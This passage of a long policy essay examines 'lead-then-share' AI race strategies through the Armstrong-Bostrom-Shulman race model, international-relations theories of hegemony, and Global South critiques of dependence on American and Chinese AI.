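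Amodei had largely accepted the argument about time by September 2026, when he called for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

### A model of cutting corners

Unlike Tegmark's essay, the older paper *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) uses a mathematical model, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed level of capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winning team's safety level.

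A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* = 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the gap between them is Δ. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the laggard can overtake only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ, so its chance of success is at best just under *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. It will therefore stay behind as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*. The leader takes as many precautions as it can without tempting the laggard to overtake, so its safety level is Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ is larger than *e*.

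Suppose a leader has a capability of 0.9, a laggard has 0.1, and enmity is 1. The laggard gets nothing from losing, so it will drop every precaution and score 0.1. The leader can devote 0.8 to safety and still just finish first, which leaves a 20% risk of disaster. If the laggard's capability is 0.8 instead, the same leader can devote only 0.1 to safety, and the risk rises to 90%.

If enmity is 0.5, a leader with the wide gap can be completely safe without losing the race. With the narrow gap, the risk is still 80%, because the laggard is so close that even a mild preference for winning tempts it to take risks.

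Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when chance decides how capable each team is. These are the results of their formulas when capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
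| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every column. More teams increase it here, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than corner-cutting. Extra teams then make it less likely that a weak and reckless one wins. The risk also generally falls as skill matters more. When skill hardly matters, every team drops its precautions.

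Surprisingly, information makes the race in the model more dangerous. A team that doesn't know where it stands settles on a moderate level of safety, while teams that know they are neck and neck take greater risks. This is a problem for critics who want inspections, since inspectors might reveal how close the race is. But the teams in the model can't make agreements, so the model leaves out the main benefit of inspections, which is checking that agreements are kept. Armstrong and his co-authors themselves warn that secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

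### A lead as a safety margin

The formula supports both sides. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner wants a two-year lead, which is the wide gap, and fears a two-month lead, which is the narrow one. Anthropic makes the same point when it warns against a neck-and-neck race.

Anthropic adds that it matters who leads the race. It reports that only three of 13 top Chinese AI developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. It also cites an American government test in which a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, under a common trick for getting round safeguards, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures concern misuse and are little help in judging who could control a superintelligence, but they are some reason to think that a Chinese front-runner would have been less careful than an American one.

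The size of the lead is a problem for this argument. In November 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Aschenbrenner thought a delay of that length might be necessary at a critical moment, so a single such pause would have used up the whole lead. He and Anthropic therefore want a larger lead, and have to explain how to get it without making things worse.

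In the model, safety depends on the gap divided by enmity, so doubling the gap doesn't help if enmity doubles too. For example, suppose the gap between the United States and China is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. The leader's safety is 0.4 and the risk is 60%. Then the United States tightens its chip controls and announces that it means to win. The gap grows to 0.3, but China comes to think that an American victory would be as bad as a disaster, so enmity rises to 1. The leader's safety falls to 0.3 and the risk rises to 70%, even though the gap has grown by half.

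The paper assigns every team the same enmity, but this calculation uses only the laggard's. How careful the United States can be depends on how bad Beijing thinks an American victory would be. Washington's view of how bad a Chinese victory would be, which advocates of a lead write about most, does not affect the result.

How the leader gets ahead also matters. Export controls widen the gap by slowing the rival, and their main drawback in the model is the enmity they create. "Scaling quickly", the other half of Amodei's 2024 plan, widens it by speeding up the leader, which leaves researchers less time with each generation of models. A country that raced for three years to gain a six-month pause might have been safer if it had gone more slowly throughout. The model can't show this because it takes capability as given.

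The sharing part of the strategy could help, in theory. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add a pledge to the model that whoever wins will give a share of the prize to good causes. Losing then hurts less, so enmity in effect falls. If the pledge covers half the prize, and the laggard values that share as highly as if it had won it, an enmity of 1 works like an enmity of 0.5. With the narrow gap, this raises the leader's safety from 0.1 to 0.2. If the laggard thinks the winner's gifts are as bad as a disaster, the pledge changes nothing. An offer that Beijing sees as a way of buying allies against it would be closer to this case. Bova and colleagues also acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to break its promise.

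The gap in the formula is between the two best teams, whatever country they are in. If two American companies are a month apart, a two-year national lead over China gives the leading company little room for caution. The companies may dislike each other less than the American and Chinese governments do, which would help. Aschenbrenner's answer is a single government project. Anthropic's 2028 paper keeps several companies in competition, so the national lead would protect them from Chinese pressure but not from one another.

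### What such a model cannot show

The model's percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure capability, safety and enmity on its scales, and a gap of 0.1 doesn't correspond to any number of months. The results also depend on how much speed a team gives up for safety. If total safety slowed a team down by half as much, the leader with the narrow gap could take twice as many precautions.

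The model also stops when the first AI is built, so it leaves out what happens to the laggard afterwards. In reality, the laggard might finish its own system a year later. In the model, the laggard drops all precautions at an enmity of 1, and *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* found a similar tendency. A wide lead could therefore end in what Roussel and his co-authors call "Subversion", which would be safe only if the careful leader could stop the reckless laggard or protect the world from its AI.

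*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment, while safety research advances at its own rate. The danger depends on how far the more advanced firm's AI is ahead of that research. At moderate levels of danger, racing and holding back can each be an equilibrium. Faster safety research and more patient firms make restraint more likely. But a race remains possible even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can build, so progress in safety research alone might not end one.

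Perhaps the model's most important assumption is that the leader knows the risk and uses its whole lead to reduce it. In the model, the leader has no other use for the lead. A real company could use it to win customers, and a government could use it to build weapons. Either might also think the risk is small, and then even a long lead would not make it careful.

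## The argument that benevolent hegemony is still hegemony

Suppose the leader in AI keeps every promise. It spends part of its lead on safety, shares the new medicines and attacks nobody. Two schools of thought in international relations would still call the result hegemony. Realists think concentrated power alarms other states whoever holds it. Critical theorists, who draw on Marx and his successors, think a dominant state is most secure when other countries gain from its order and come to see it as natural. Realists expect other countries to resist, while critical theorists expect many to go along.

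### Power without a counterweight

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz, in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), set out the realist view at a time when the United States had no rival. No world government protects one state from another, so weaker states have to think about what a strong one might do later, even if it now behaves with "moderation, restraint, and forbearance". Some build up their own strength and others form alliances, and realists call both responses balancing. Waltz's examples were reactions to rulers such as Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler. None of these rulers was benevolent, so the examples are poor tests of the claim that benevolence makes no difference.

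NATO's growth in the 1990s is a better test. Waltz accepted that President Clinton and his advisers wanted to support young democracies, and leaders such as Lech Walesa and Vaclav Havel were pressing for their countries to join. But he thought the expansion alienated the countries it left out, had no logical stopping place west of Russia, and pushed Russia towards China. Amodei's coalition would grow in a similar way, admitting one willing country after another, and a government that did not expect an invitation could see each new member as a loss.

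Waltz thought American leaders sincerely believed they were acting for peace and justice, but he also thought a powerful state defines such words to its own liking. He quoted a senior official who recalled that the Reagan administration debated whether it had the right to dictate another country's form of government, and decided it did if the country was undemocratic. Amodei's hope that AI will help dissidents topple dictators belongs to the same tradition.

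Waltz also thought that a state without rivals becomes unreliable. During the Cold War, American allies could count on protection because protecting them served American security. Without a serious threat, a dominant power acts "only when the spirit moves it". In Bosnia, by his account, the United States did nothing until Senator Robert Dole moved to make the war an election issue. This is a problem for any plan to lead first and share later, because the leader would have to keep its promise when it least needs anyone's support.

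John Mearsheimer gave a harsher version of the theory in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). No state can be certain of another's intentions, and even good intentions may change, so a great power is safest when it is stronger than all the others. Because armies cannot easily cross oceans, Mearsheimer thought no state could dominate the whole world unless it gained the power to disarm its nuclear rivals. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to provide roughly that power. If he is right, the theory predicts that Beijing will do all it can to prevent an American lead. But it also predicts that Washington will seek one, as any great power would in its place, so it gives critics little ground for blaming Washington in particular.

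In *The Unipolar Illusion* (1993), Christopher Layne predicted that balancing would return and American dominance would end between 2000 and 2010. He based this on the dominance of France in the 1660s and Britain in the 1860s, each of which faced new great powers within about fifty years. Waltz refused to give a date because he could not derive one from his theory.

China's rise came later than Layne expected, but it fits the general forecast. Peter Toft, in *From Unipolarity to Bipolarity*, allows that realists may have been right about the return of great-power politics, but doubts that their theory explains much about it. China's rise also doesn't show that American power provoked it. Waltz himself expected China to become a great power "even without trying very hard", through growth alone, and such growth upsets the balance of power whether or not the growing country fears another.

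### How an order comes to look natural

E. H. Carr, a British historian and former diplomat, wrote about the ideas of dominant powers in *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939). Victorian liberals believed that free trade was good for every country, but it was especially good for Britain, whose factories had the least to fear from competition. Carr called this belief the doctrine of the harmony of interests and thought that privileged groups invoked it "in perfect sincerity". The belief was persuasive because it was often partly true, but it also protected Britain's position.

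Anthropic argues in its 2028 paper that the rules for AI will help determine "whose interests it ultimately serves", and that elected governments should therefore be responsible for them. Carr would ask who elects those governments. Indonesians choose their own leaders but have no vote in American elections. Anthropic is contrasting elected governments with authoritarian regimes, which answer to even fewer people, so Carr's question doesn't make Beijing a better rule-maker. But "democratic" describes how a government treats its own voters, which is little guide to how it will treat everyone else.

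Robert Cox, a Canadian scholar and former senior official at the International Labour Organization, explained why the others might accept such rules. His 1983 essay, since published in Spanish as Cox (2016), *Gramsci, hegemonía y relaciones internacionales*, took its idea of hegemony from Antonio Gramsci, the Italian communist leader. Gramsci observed that the ruling classes of northern Europe had made concessions to workers that left capitalism in place and made it easier to live with. Schools, churches and newspapers taught people to expect the existing order. Gramsci borrowed Machiavelli's image of power as a centaur, half man and half beast, to describe the mixture of consent and force. Where hegemony is working, rulers rely mostly on consent and keep force for exceptional cases.

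Cox applied this to relations between countries. He wanted to reserve the word "hegemony" for an order that most states find compatible with their own interests, and to call one country's plain control of another "domination". A hegemonic order has rules that are universal in form. Between about 1845 and 1875, Britain promoted free trade and the gold standard as sound economics for everyone, and could make countries on the periphery obey the rules of the market. The United States founded a second order of this kind after 1945. Cox saw no hegemony between 1875 and 1945. Defenders of American leadership could cite those dates as easily as its critics, because the period without hegemony included both world wars.

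In Cox's account, hegemony depends heavily on international organisations. They write down the rules that help the dominant economy expand and make those rules look legitimate. They allow exceptions so that weaker countries can adjust without much harm. They also recruit talented people from those countries, who may hope to change the system but mostly end up taking its methods home. Cox compared hegemony to a pillow that absorbs blows until the attacker finds it comfortable to rest on.

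Radical ideas can be absorbed in the same way. "Self-reliance" began as a call for poor countries to develop independently of the world economy. According to Cox, international agencies turned it into a name for welfare programmes in which the rural poor looked after themselves. Demands for "AI sovereignty", meaning national control over the AI a country depends on, could be weakened similarly if the phrase came to mean a local data centre running American models on American chips.

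### The carrot as a way of winning consent

Much of Amodei's "carrot" fits Cox's description. The coalition's standards are universal in form, since any country could in principle reject AI-powered repression. Cox noted that a hegemonic state first consults second-rank countries and secures their support. Amodei and Aschenbrenner would likewise start with America's closest partners.

The gains are also of the kind Cox had in mind, real but limited by the leader's vital interests. A country that accepted Aschenbrenner's wider offer might become much richer and healthier. But it would have given up its own superintelligence project, so it would depend on the alliance for the technology behind those gains and would have to think hard before opposing the alliance on anything else.

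The "stick" fits Cox's concept of hegemony less well. Force stays in the background in Cox's account, but Amodei calls for military superiority alongside the benefits in his 2024 essay. The strategy towards China is closer to domination. Cox mentions an older idea that describes this combination better. In the debates of the Communist International, some revolutionaries held that workers should exercise hegemony over allied classes and dictatorship over enemy ones. The entente strategy similarly divides countries into those the coalition can win over and those it can only overpower.

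Two different complaints are often called complaints about hegemony. Cox thought that when Chinese leaders accused the Soviet Union of "hegemonism", they meant something like domination or imperialism. China's present complaint about the United States is mostly of that kind. A country that gladly accepts the benefits of AI, and later finds that it cannot refuse the terms, has the other complaint, which is about hegemony in Cox's sense.

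Cox's theory is hard to use as a test of a particular plan. A leader that refuses to share is dominating, and one that shares is winning consent, so nothing a leader does could clear it of hegemony. A health minister deciding whether to accept an AI system that diagnoses tuberculosis learns little from hearing that the offer is hegemonic. It is more useful to ask whether the followers could change the rules against the leader's wishes, and whether they could get something as good elsewhere.

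Amodei's June 2026 plan does not describe any procedure by which members could outvote the United States. It is also ambiguous about who would be cut off from the supply chain for AI. In one sentence he wants the coalition to deny it to "those outside it", and in the next paragraph only to "adversaries". The difference could determine whether a neutral country can buy advanced chips at all.

### The defence of a benevolent leader

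The economic historian Charles Kindleberger gave the best-known defence of leadership in *The World in Depression* (1973). He thought the slump of the 1930s was so deep and long partly because Britain could no longer stabilise the world economy and the United States would not. Some country had to keep its markets open and lend in a crisis when nobody else would. These services are public goods, meaning that countries can benefit from them without paying, so each prefers to leave the cost to others. One very large country may gain enough to provide them anyway. Later scholars called this hegemonic stability theory.

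Some of what an AI leader could provide would be a public good in Kindleberger's sense. A published method for keeping AI systems under control would help everybody, and so would early warning of an engineered virus. But access to the best models is not a public good when the coalition offers it as an inducement, because an inducement works only if it can be withheld. Kindleberger's argument therefore supports a leader that gives safety research away, but not one that makes access to the best models depend on a country's foreign policy.

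In *Toward a Neo-Reaganite Foreign Policy* (1996), the American neoconservatives William Kristol and Robert Kagan urged the United States to pursue "benevolent global hegemony" and to spend much more on its armed forces to keep it. They believed that American dominance benefited other countries too, and that most major powers welcomed it. This belief is a fair example of what Carr meant by the harmony of interests. Their article shows that people can seek hegemony openly and for reasons they think good.

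G. John Ikenberry took the fear of concentrated power more seriously. In *After Victory* (2001), he asked what a state should do with its dominance after winning a great war. If it bullies other states, they will resist or drift away. Ikenberry argued that it can do better by binding itself to institutions that limit how it uses its power and give weaker states a voice. In return, those states accept an order that may outlast its dominance. He thought the United States had done this with its allies after 1945.

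Waltz had argued that such bonds hold only while the strong state wants them to. When the postwar monetary system no longer suited the United States, President Nixon overturned it in 1971. When France and Germany considered a separate European defence body in 1991, a senior American official wrote to the European members of NATO to warn against independent positions. Ikenberry's defenders can answer that the alliance survived and its members chose to stay. Both accounts fit those facts, because weaker states may value an institution that the leader can still override when it cares enough.

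Ikenberry still offers the best answer to the charge of hegemony, but lead-then-share plans use only part of it. Amodei's coalition would require safeguards for civil liberties, which would presumably apply to the United States too. But each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. This protects small countries from interference, but it also leaves the largest member free to reverse its decisions about sharing chips or models.

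In Ikenberry's account, a victorious state accepts limits at the height of its power because it expects to decline and wants good rules in place when it does. Amodei hoped in 2024 that democracies could turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. A leader that believes it can do this has less reason to accept limits.

### Why few states resisted after 1991

Hardly any major state tried to balance against the United States in the decade after the Soviet collapse, which is a problem for balancing theory. William Wohlforth's explanation in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) was that America's advantage in wealth, arms and technology was so large that a challenge looked futile. Any state that tried would also have alarmed its neighbours first, while the United States was an ocean away. Waltz, who expected a new balance to form eventually, quoted a European diplomat who said that Europeans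 could agree on American leadership but not on "one of our own".

Waltz thought other states had not yet balanced against the United States because the Cold War had left too few great powers to form a new balance quickly. Some scholars thought the reason was that American power was friendly, but Waltz dismissed the idea that the United States was "so nice" that nobody feared it.

Which explanation is right matters for AI. If friendliness kept other states calm, a friendly leader in AI can hope for the same. If they were calm because they had no chance of catching up, a lead of one or two years over a country that makes its own chips and models is a much weaker deterrent. Wohlforth and Stephen Brooks later argued, in *World Out of Balance* (2008), that balancing theory applies to states trying to become dominant, not to one that already is. By that reasoning, the calm of the 1990s is a poor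 guide to AI, because Beijing still has time to prevent an American lead from becoming decisive.

Nuclear weapons may also explain some of the calm. By Waltz's count, China in 2000 had only five to seven missiles that could hit almost any American target, and a dozen or more that could reach the west coast. He doubted that Washington would risk Seattle and San Francisco by trying to destroy all of those missiles. A state with that protection can tolerate a much stronger one. Nuno Monteiro, in *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014), also thinks American dominance could last in a nuclear world, although he expects it to bring frequent wars. He adds that the United States must accommodate the economic growth of its main competitors, above all China.

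Lead-then-share strategies put both conditions in doubt. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent, and export controls hold back an industry that may drive future growth. If Monteiro is right about what makes dominance tolerable to a rival, a decisive lead in AI would be harder for China to live with than American dominance was in 2000.

### From theory to superintelligence

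Maurizio Tinnirello applied Mearsheimer's kind of realism to AI in a 2019 book chapter on AI and global hegemony. Rendall and colleagues cite him when they write that superintelligence could take international relations "from anarchy to hierarchy", from a world with no ruler to a world with one. Balancing would then end because no state could do it. Rendall and colleagues add that if people lose control of the system, the new ruler might not be a state.

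Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh (2024) approached the same problem from republican constitutionalism, a tradition whose adherents fear unchecked rulers as much as lawless rivalry. Deudney and Singh wrote that a superintelligence would have powers that people traditionally ascribed to "gods and God". A republican constitutionalist would ask what could restrain the owner of such a system, and would not accept the owner's good character as an answer.

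Aschenbrenner calls his outlook "AGI realism", and one of its tenets is that America must lead. Amodei also used realist language in his January 2025 essay on DeepSeek and export controls, where he wrote that keeping millions of chips from China could produce a "unipolar world", at least for a time. A student of international relations soon replied that both men had overlooked whether a world with one dominant power is stable, a question the discipline has debated for decades.

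This critic doubted that winning a technological race would be enough to bring hegemony, because hegemony also requires trade, willing allies and institutions that others respect. At the height of its power in the 1990s, the United States withdrew from Somalia and failed to stop India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons. Superior AI might not have changed either outcome. A sudden American advantage could also unsettle allies as well as rivals.

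Like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, the critic doubted that a modest lead would bring lasting dominance, and warned that the leader might have to enforce its safety rules with military threats. The critic objected to relying entirely on dominance, but still wanted liberal democracies to shape AI and thought export controls could coexist with cooperation.

This criticism is in some tension with Cox's. If an AI lead would be too small to let a country order the world, people have less reason to worry about living under that country's order. But a lead could be large enough to frighten other states and still too small to let the leader govern them. The United States would then face the resistance that Waltz expected without gaining the influence that Kindleberger thought could be useful.

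The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes a "common sense" in which the present course of AI looks inevitable, and essential to American prosperity and dominance. Gramsci used the same term for beliefs that people absorb without examining them. Cox thought that a world hegemony begins when a ruling class extends abroad the hegemony it has already established at home. If he was right, persuading Americans that there is no alternative to the AI race would be an early step towards persuading others.

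### Whether the hegemony is disguised

Some critics suspect that advocates of a lead are hiding their real aims, but the evidence is thin. Tegmark reports in *The Hopium Wars* that people privately call the entente strategy "hegemony" or "crush China", though he doesn't name them, and we can't tell from their remarks what Amodei believes. James O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, points out that the loudest prophets of superintelligence are the people building it. According to Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*, he warns that those who accept AGI as inevitable stop asking whether anyone should build it. A financial interest is a good reason to check someone's arguments carefully, but that person may still believe them.

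Current Affairs, an American left-wing magazine, instead accuses Amodei of naivety. It calls his view of international relations, with good democracies on one side and bad autocracies on the other, "shockingly simplistic", but also counts him among the most thoughtful leaders in the industry. If he is naive about American power, he is probably not lying about it. The plans are also fairly open about seeking military superiority.

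None of the theories requires bad faith. Waltz wrote that the United States frightened others "with benign intent", Carr allowed for perfect sincerity, and Cox's argument is about who makes the rules and who has to adapt to them. But the theories also cannot be used to show bad faith, because if good and bad motives lead to the same dependence, the dependence is not evidence of either.

These arguments do give good grounds for criticizing the strategy's effects. If a coalition controls the supply of the best chips and models and sets the terms for access, other countries become dependent on it, however kind its leaders are. Beijing has reason to worry about what later leaders would do with the advantage. But the arguments don't settle whether dependence would be worse than the alternatives, and a country might reasonably prefer a generous hegemon to a violent struggle between equals.

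Sincere beliefs can also be selective, and critics have more evidence for this. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei worries that powerful AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". He proposes that any person or organisation facing adverse government action should have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government may use against them. The Decoder notes in *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* that he sees the state as both a legitimate protector and a potential tyrant.

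Amodei's foreign policy plan has no such rule of equal access for countries outside the coalition. Waltz had asked whether unbalanced power was any less dangerous between countries than within one. Amodei can answer that China's government would use powerful AI for repression, but this does not address the concerns of a neutral democracy that prefers to stay outside. The safeguards he requires of members would protect their own citizens, but the neutral country would have to trust the coalition with a kind of power he would not trust his own government to hold unchecked at home.

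## The argument from the Global South and from internationalists

Critics in the Global South and internationalists make two complaints about lead-then-share strategies, usually together. They argue that people whose lives AI will change should help decide how companies build it and how governments control it. They also object that a leader that can withdraw access to AI has power over everyone who relies on it.

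The complaints about having no say and about dependence need separate answers. Suppose the coalition gives every clinic in Malawi a free AI system that reads chest X-rays and runs on servers in Virginia. Malawian doctors could have a say by helping choose which diseases it covers and how many false alarms to tolerate, but Washington could still switch the system off. Letting the clinics download the model and run it themselves would prevent that, but wouldn't give the doctors a say in its design.

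### A closed club and global risks

Jordan Ryan, a former UN official, makes the argument about voice in reply to Amodei's June 2026 plan. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026), an essay for the Toda Peace Institute in Tokyo, he welcomes Amodei's proposal that governments should be able to block dangerous models but objects to the international half of the plan. Neither an engineered virus nor an AI system that had escaped human control would stop at the coalition's borders.

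Ryan thinks that rules for such risks need verification and legitimacy, and that a closed coalition will struggle to provide either. Inspectors need access wherever the danger is, including in countries the coalition doesn't trust. Governments are also more likely to follow rules they helped write. He adds that many developing countries, which Amodei's essay barely mentions, have weak defences against cyberattacks and hospitals with little spare capacity, so a disaster could hit them especially hard.

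His model is the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and the inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which governments designed for rivals as well as friends. This is a good precedent for wide membership but a poor one for giving members an equal say. The treaty recognised five nuclear powers and required everyone else to do without the weapons, and India refused to sign partly because of that inequality. Still, nearly every state joined, so an unequal bargain can evidently attract most of the world.

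Verification may not need wide membership yet, either. As long as only a few American and Chinese companies can build the most dangerous systems, inspectors mainly need access to those two countries, and Washington and Beijing could arrange that between themselves. Malawi and Peru would become essential to verification only when developers in many countries could build such systems, as Rendall and colleagues expect in the long run. Ryan's point about legitimacy doesn't depend on who can build these systems, because people in Malawi and Peru are already exposed to the risk.

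Ryan proposes that the UN General Assembly start work on verification before the next major leap in capability, using what diplomats learned from arms control between hostile states. The countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks would have a central part in setting standards for testing and reporting. A body with a broader membership than any one coalition would certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. He does not explain why Washington or Beijing would accept that body's authority over its companies.

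Amodei could answer that his coalition would be open to poorer democracies such as India, Indonesia and Brazil, which together have nearly two billion people. But his plan has no voting procedure, so it is unclear how much influence they would gain by joining.

### How few countries make AI

Aditya Vashistha, who leads Cornell University's Global AI Initiative, is more concerned with everyday uses of AI. His TIME essay, *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* (2026), criticizes both countries. According to Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026), he points out that schools, hospitals and government offices worldwide are adopting AI, while people elsewhere decide which languages it supports, whose values it reflects and what counts as safe. He thinks the billions of people outside the United States and China deserve a say in these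 decisions.

His figures come from three organisations. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection by a research group that tracks AI trends, includes an estimate, based on customs records, of where the world's AI chips have gone since 2022. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) covers the electricity that data centres use. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* counts researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, by where they worked in 2025.

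| Measure | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| New AI compute, 2022 to June 2026 (Epoch AI) | 72% | 10% | 18% |
| Electricity used by data centres, 2024 (IEA) | 45% | 25% | 30% |
| NeurIPS researchers, 2025 (Carnegie Endowment) | 34% | 41% | 25% |

"Everyone else" includes many rich countries. Europe alone used 15% of the electricity, half of what remained after the United States and China. The electricity figures also cover all data centres, not only those used for AI. The Global South's share is therefore smaller than the table suggests. The IEA estimates that developing economies other than China have half of the world's internet users but less than 10% of its data centre capacity. Africa and Latin America together have 3% of AI compute, according to Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide*.

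The compute figures count chips by location rather than by owner. Epoch AI separately estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Some of the chips outside the United States probably belong to these companies, so other countries may control less compute than they host. The American lead is also growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch's data, puts the American share of new compute at 78% in the first half of 2026.

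In Carnegie's sample, which covers about 40% of the conference's authors, the United States and China's combined share of researchers rose only from 73% to 75% between 2022 and 2025, but China overtook the United States. South Korea's and Singapore's shares grew, while India's fell by two percentage points.

Vashistha's figures show where AI comes from, which is only indirect evidence of who has a say in it. The European Union has few frontier developers, but companies that want to sell AI there have to follow its AI Act. A small country has much less of this influence, because leaving its market costs a company less than redesigning a product. The concentration exists even without an entente strategy, but a successful lead-then-share plan would make it a goal of policy, at least where China is concerned, and might make it last longer.

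### When a supplier can cut off access

According to an account of a discussion at Duke University, countries that rely on someone else's infrastructure lose bargaining power over price and access. If their researchers cannot afford compute, they also cannot build AI systems or audit the ones their governments buy. This also weakens their voice, because it is hard to argue usefully about a system that nobody in the country can examine.

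The leader's power over a country that uses its model depends on the country's best alternative. Suppose access to the leader's model is worth 100 to the country, and the best substitute is worth 90. The country would lose only 10 by switching, so it would refuse to give up more than that to keep access. If the substitute is worth 40, the leader can demand concessions worth up to 60. Anthropic's 2028 plan would widen the gap between the leader's model and the best substitute if it lengthened the American lead and kept Chinese suppliers out of other markets. Better American models could still leave the country better off, but it would have more to lose by refusing the leader's demands.

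For now, there are substitutes. Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, reports that many African developers have turned to Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, developers have published more than 150,000 variants of Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and 83,000 of Google's models. Alibaba cannot take back downloaded copies, but it could stop publishing new versions.

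Munga doesn't think these developers are taking China's side. The Ugandan developer of Sunflower, a multilingual language model, built it on Qwen but used Google's open-weight Gemma for newer work. The smaller Gemma models needed less computing power and could run on phones. They could also handle speech, which matters where many people cannot read.

Open-weight models still need chips and electricity. CSIS's *From Divide to Delivery* says that most of South Asia, Southeast Asia and Latin America depend on infrastructure elsewhere. A Bolivian hospital that runs a free model on rented American servers no longer depends on the model's developer, but it still depends on the company that owns the servers. Even the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which have invested heavily in data centres, still rely on American chips and operators, according to ORF Middle East. India's national programme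 began in 2024 with a budget of $1.25 billion and about 34,000 chips, enough for some domestic capacity but well short of the frontier.

Using open-weight models to reduce dependence can also conflict with Ryan's proposal for reducing global risk. He wants an international body that could restrict the most dangerous systems, but it couldn't recall an open-weight model once people had copied it. A developing country with a seat on that body might therefore have to vote on banning the kind of model that makes it least dependent.

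### Data colonialism and decolonial AI

Some scholars connect this dependence with the history of empire. Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias developed the idea of "data colonialism" in *The Costs of Connection* (2019). They argue that companies treat records of people's daily lives as colonisers treated land, as a raw material there for the taking. They compare the terms of service on websites with the Requerimiento, a demand for submission that conquistadors read aloud in Spanish to people who could not understand it.

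Couldry and Mejias see data collection as something both American and Chinese companies do, including to people at home, and not only as something the West does to poorer countries. They do not claim that it is as violent as conquest. ORF America's *Grids Will Decide the Global South’s AI Future* gives a more economic version of the complaint. Developing countries have few data centres, so much of their data goes abroad for storage and analysis. This makes the Global South a "net exporter of data" that earns little from the trade.

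Unlike gold, data stays with its original owner after someone copies it. The country loses a share of the profits and some control over how others use the data. Another common complaint, which Vashistha also makes, is that models have too little data from poorer countries and work badly in their languages. People who object to extraction want companies to take less or pay more, but better language coverage requires companies to collect more. Both demands make sense if communities can decide what to provide and on what terms, but that argument is more about having a say than about ownership.

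Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac made the wider argument in *Decolonial AI* (2020). They used the word "coloniality" for patterns of power that outlast colonial rule. Their examples included foreign companies paying workers low wages to label data, and the consultancy Cambridge Analytica testing its campaign tools on voters in Nigeria and Kenya before using them in the United States and Britain. They also pointed out that rich countries dominated the debate about AI ethics. Mohamed and Isaac worked at DeepMind, so some of this criticism came from inside a leading AI company.

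One of their remedies is "reverse tutelage", in which developers in rich countries learn from the people they are used to instructing. By this standard, a benefit-sharing programme is paternalistic if the donor alone decides what the recipients need. In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020), the Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane was more concerned with dependence, arguing that imported AI crowds out local products and leaves the continent reliant on Western software.

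These writers identify real abuses, but readers can't tell from the label "colonial" which terms of an arrangement should change. A tool that a company secretly tests on Kenyan voters is very different from an X-ray system that Malawi's health ministry asked for and can replace.

### What Southern governments want

Brazil's government has made both complaints. Tech Policy Press' *How Brazil’s AI Governance Vision Got Sidelined at the India Summit* quotes President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva as saying at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that when a few control the algorithms and digital infrastructure, "we are not talking about innovation, but about domination." He accused a handful of conglomerates of appropriating Brazilians' data without an equivalent return, and presented his agreements with India as a way to avoid a new "Cold War between two powers". *Lula Calls for UN-Led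 AI Governance to Prevent Tech Domination* reports that he also asked for multilateral governance of AI with a central role for the UN.

India, the host, put more weight on investment. *AI Impact Summit 2026*, by the Paraguayan digital rights group TEDIC, contrasts Brazil's emphasis on social justice and regulation with Prime Minister Narendra Modi's announcements of large contracts with Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. India's IT minister said the summit had secured more than $250 billion in infrastructure commitments, according to NewsX's *What Is Delhi AI Declaration Signed by US, Russia, China*.

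Modi also wanted influence, and Mahapatra (2026), in *India AI Impact Summit*, describes how Modi presented India as an emerging power in AI governance. But a large country can gain influence through its market and diplomacy without small countries gaining any new rights. CircleID's *AI: The Squandered Opportunity in India* complains that Delhi is tilting towards the United States and that Brazil may end up isolated.

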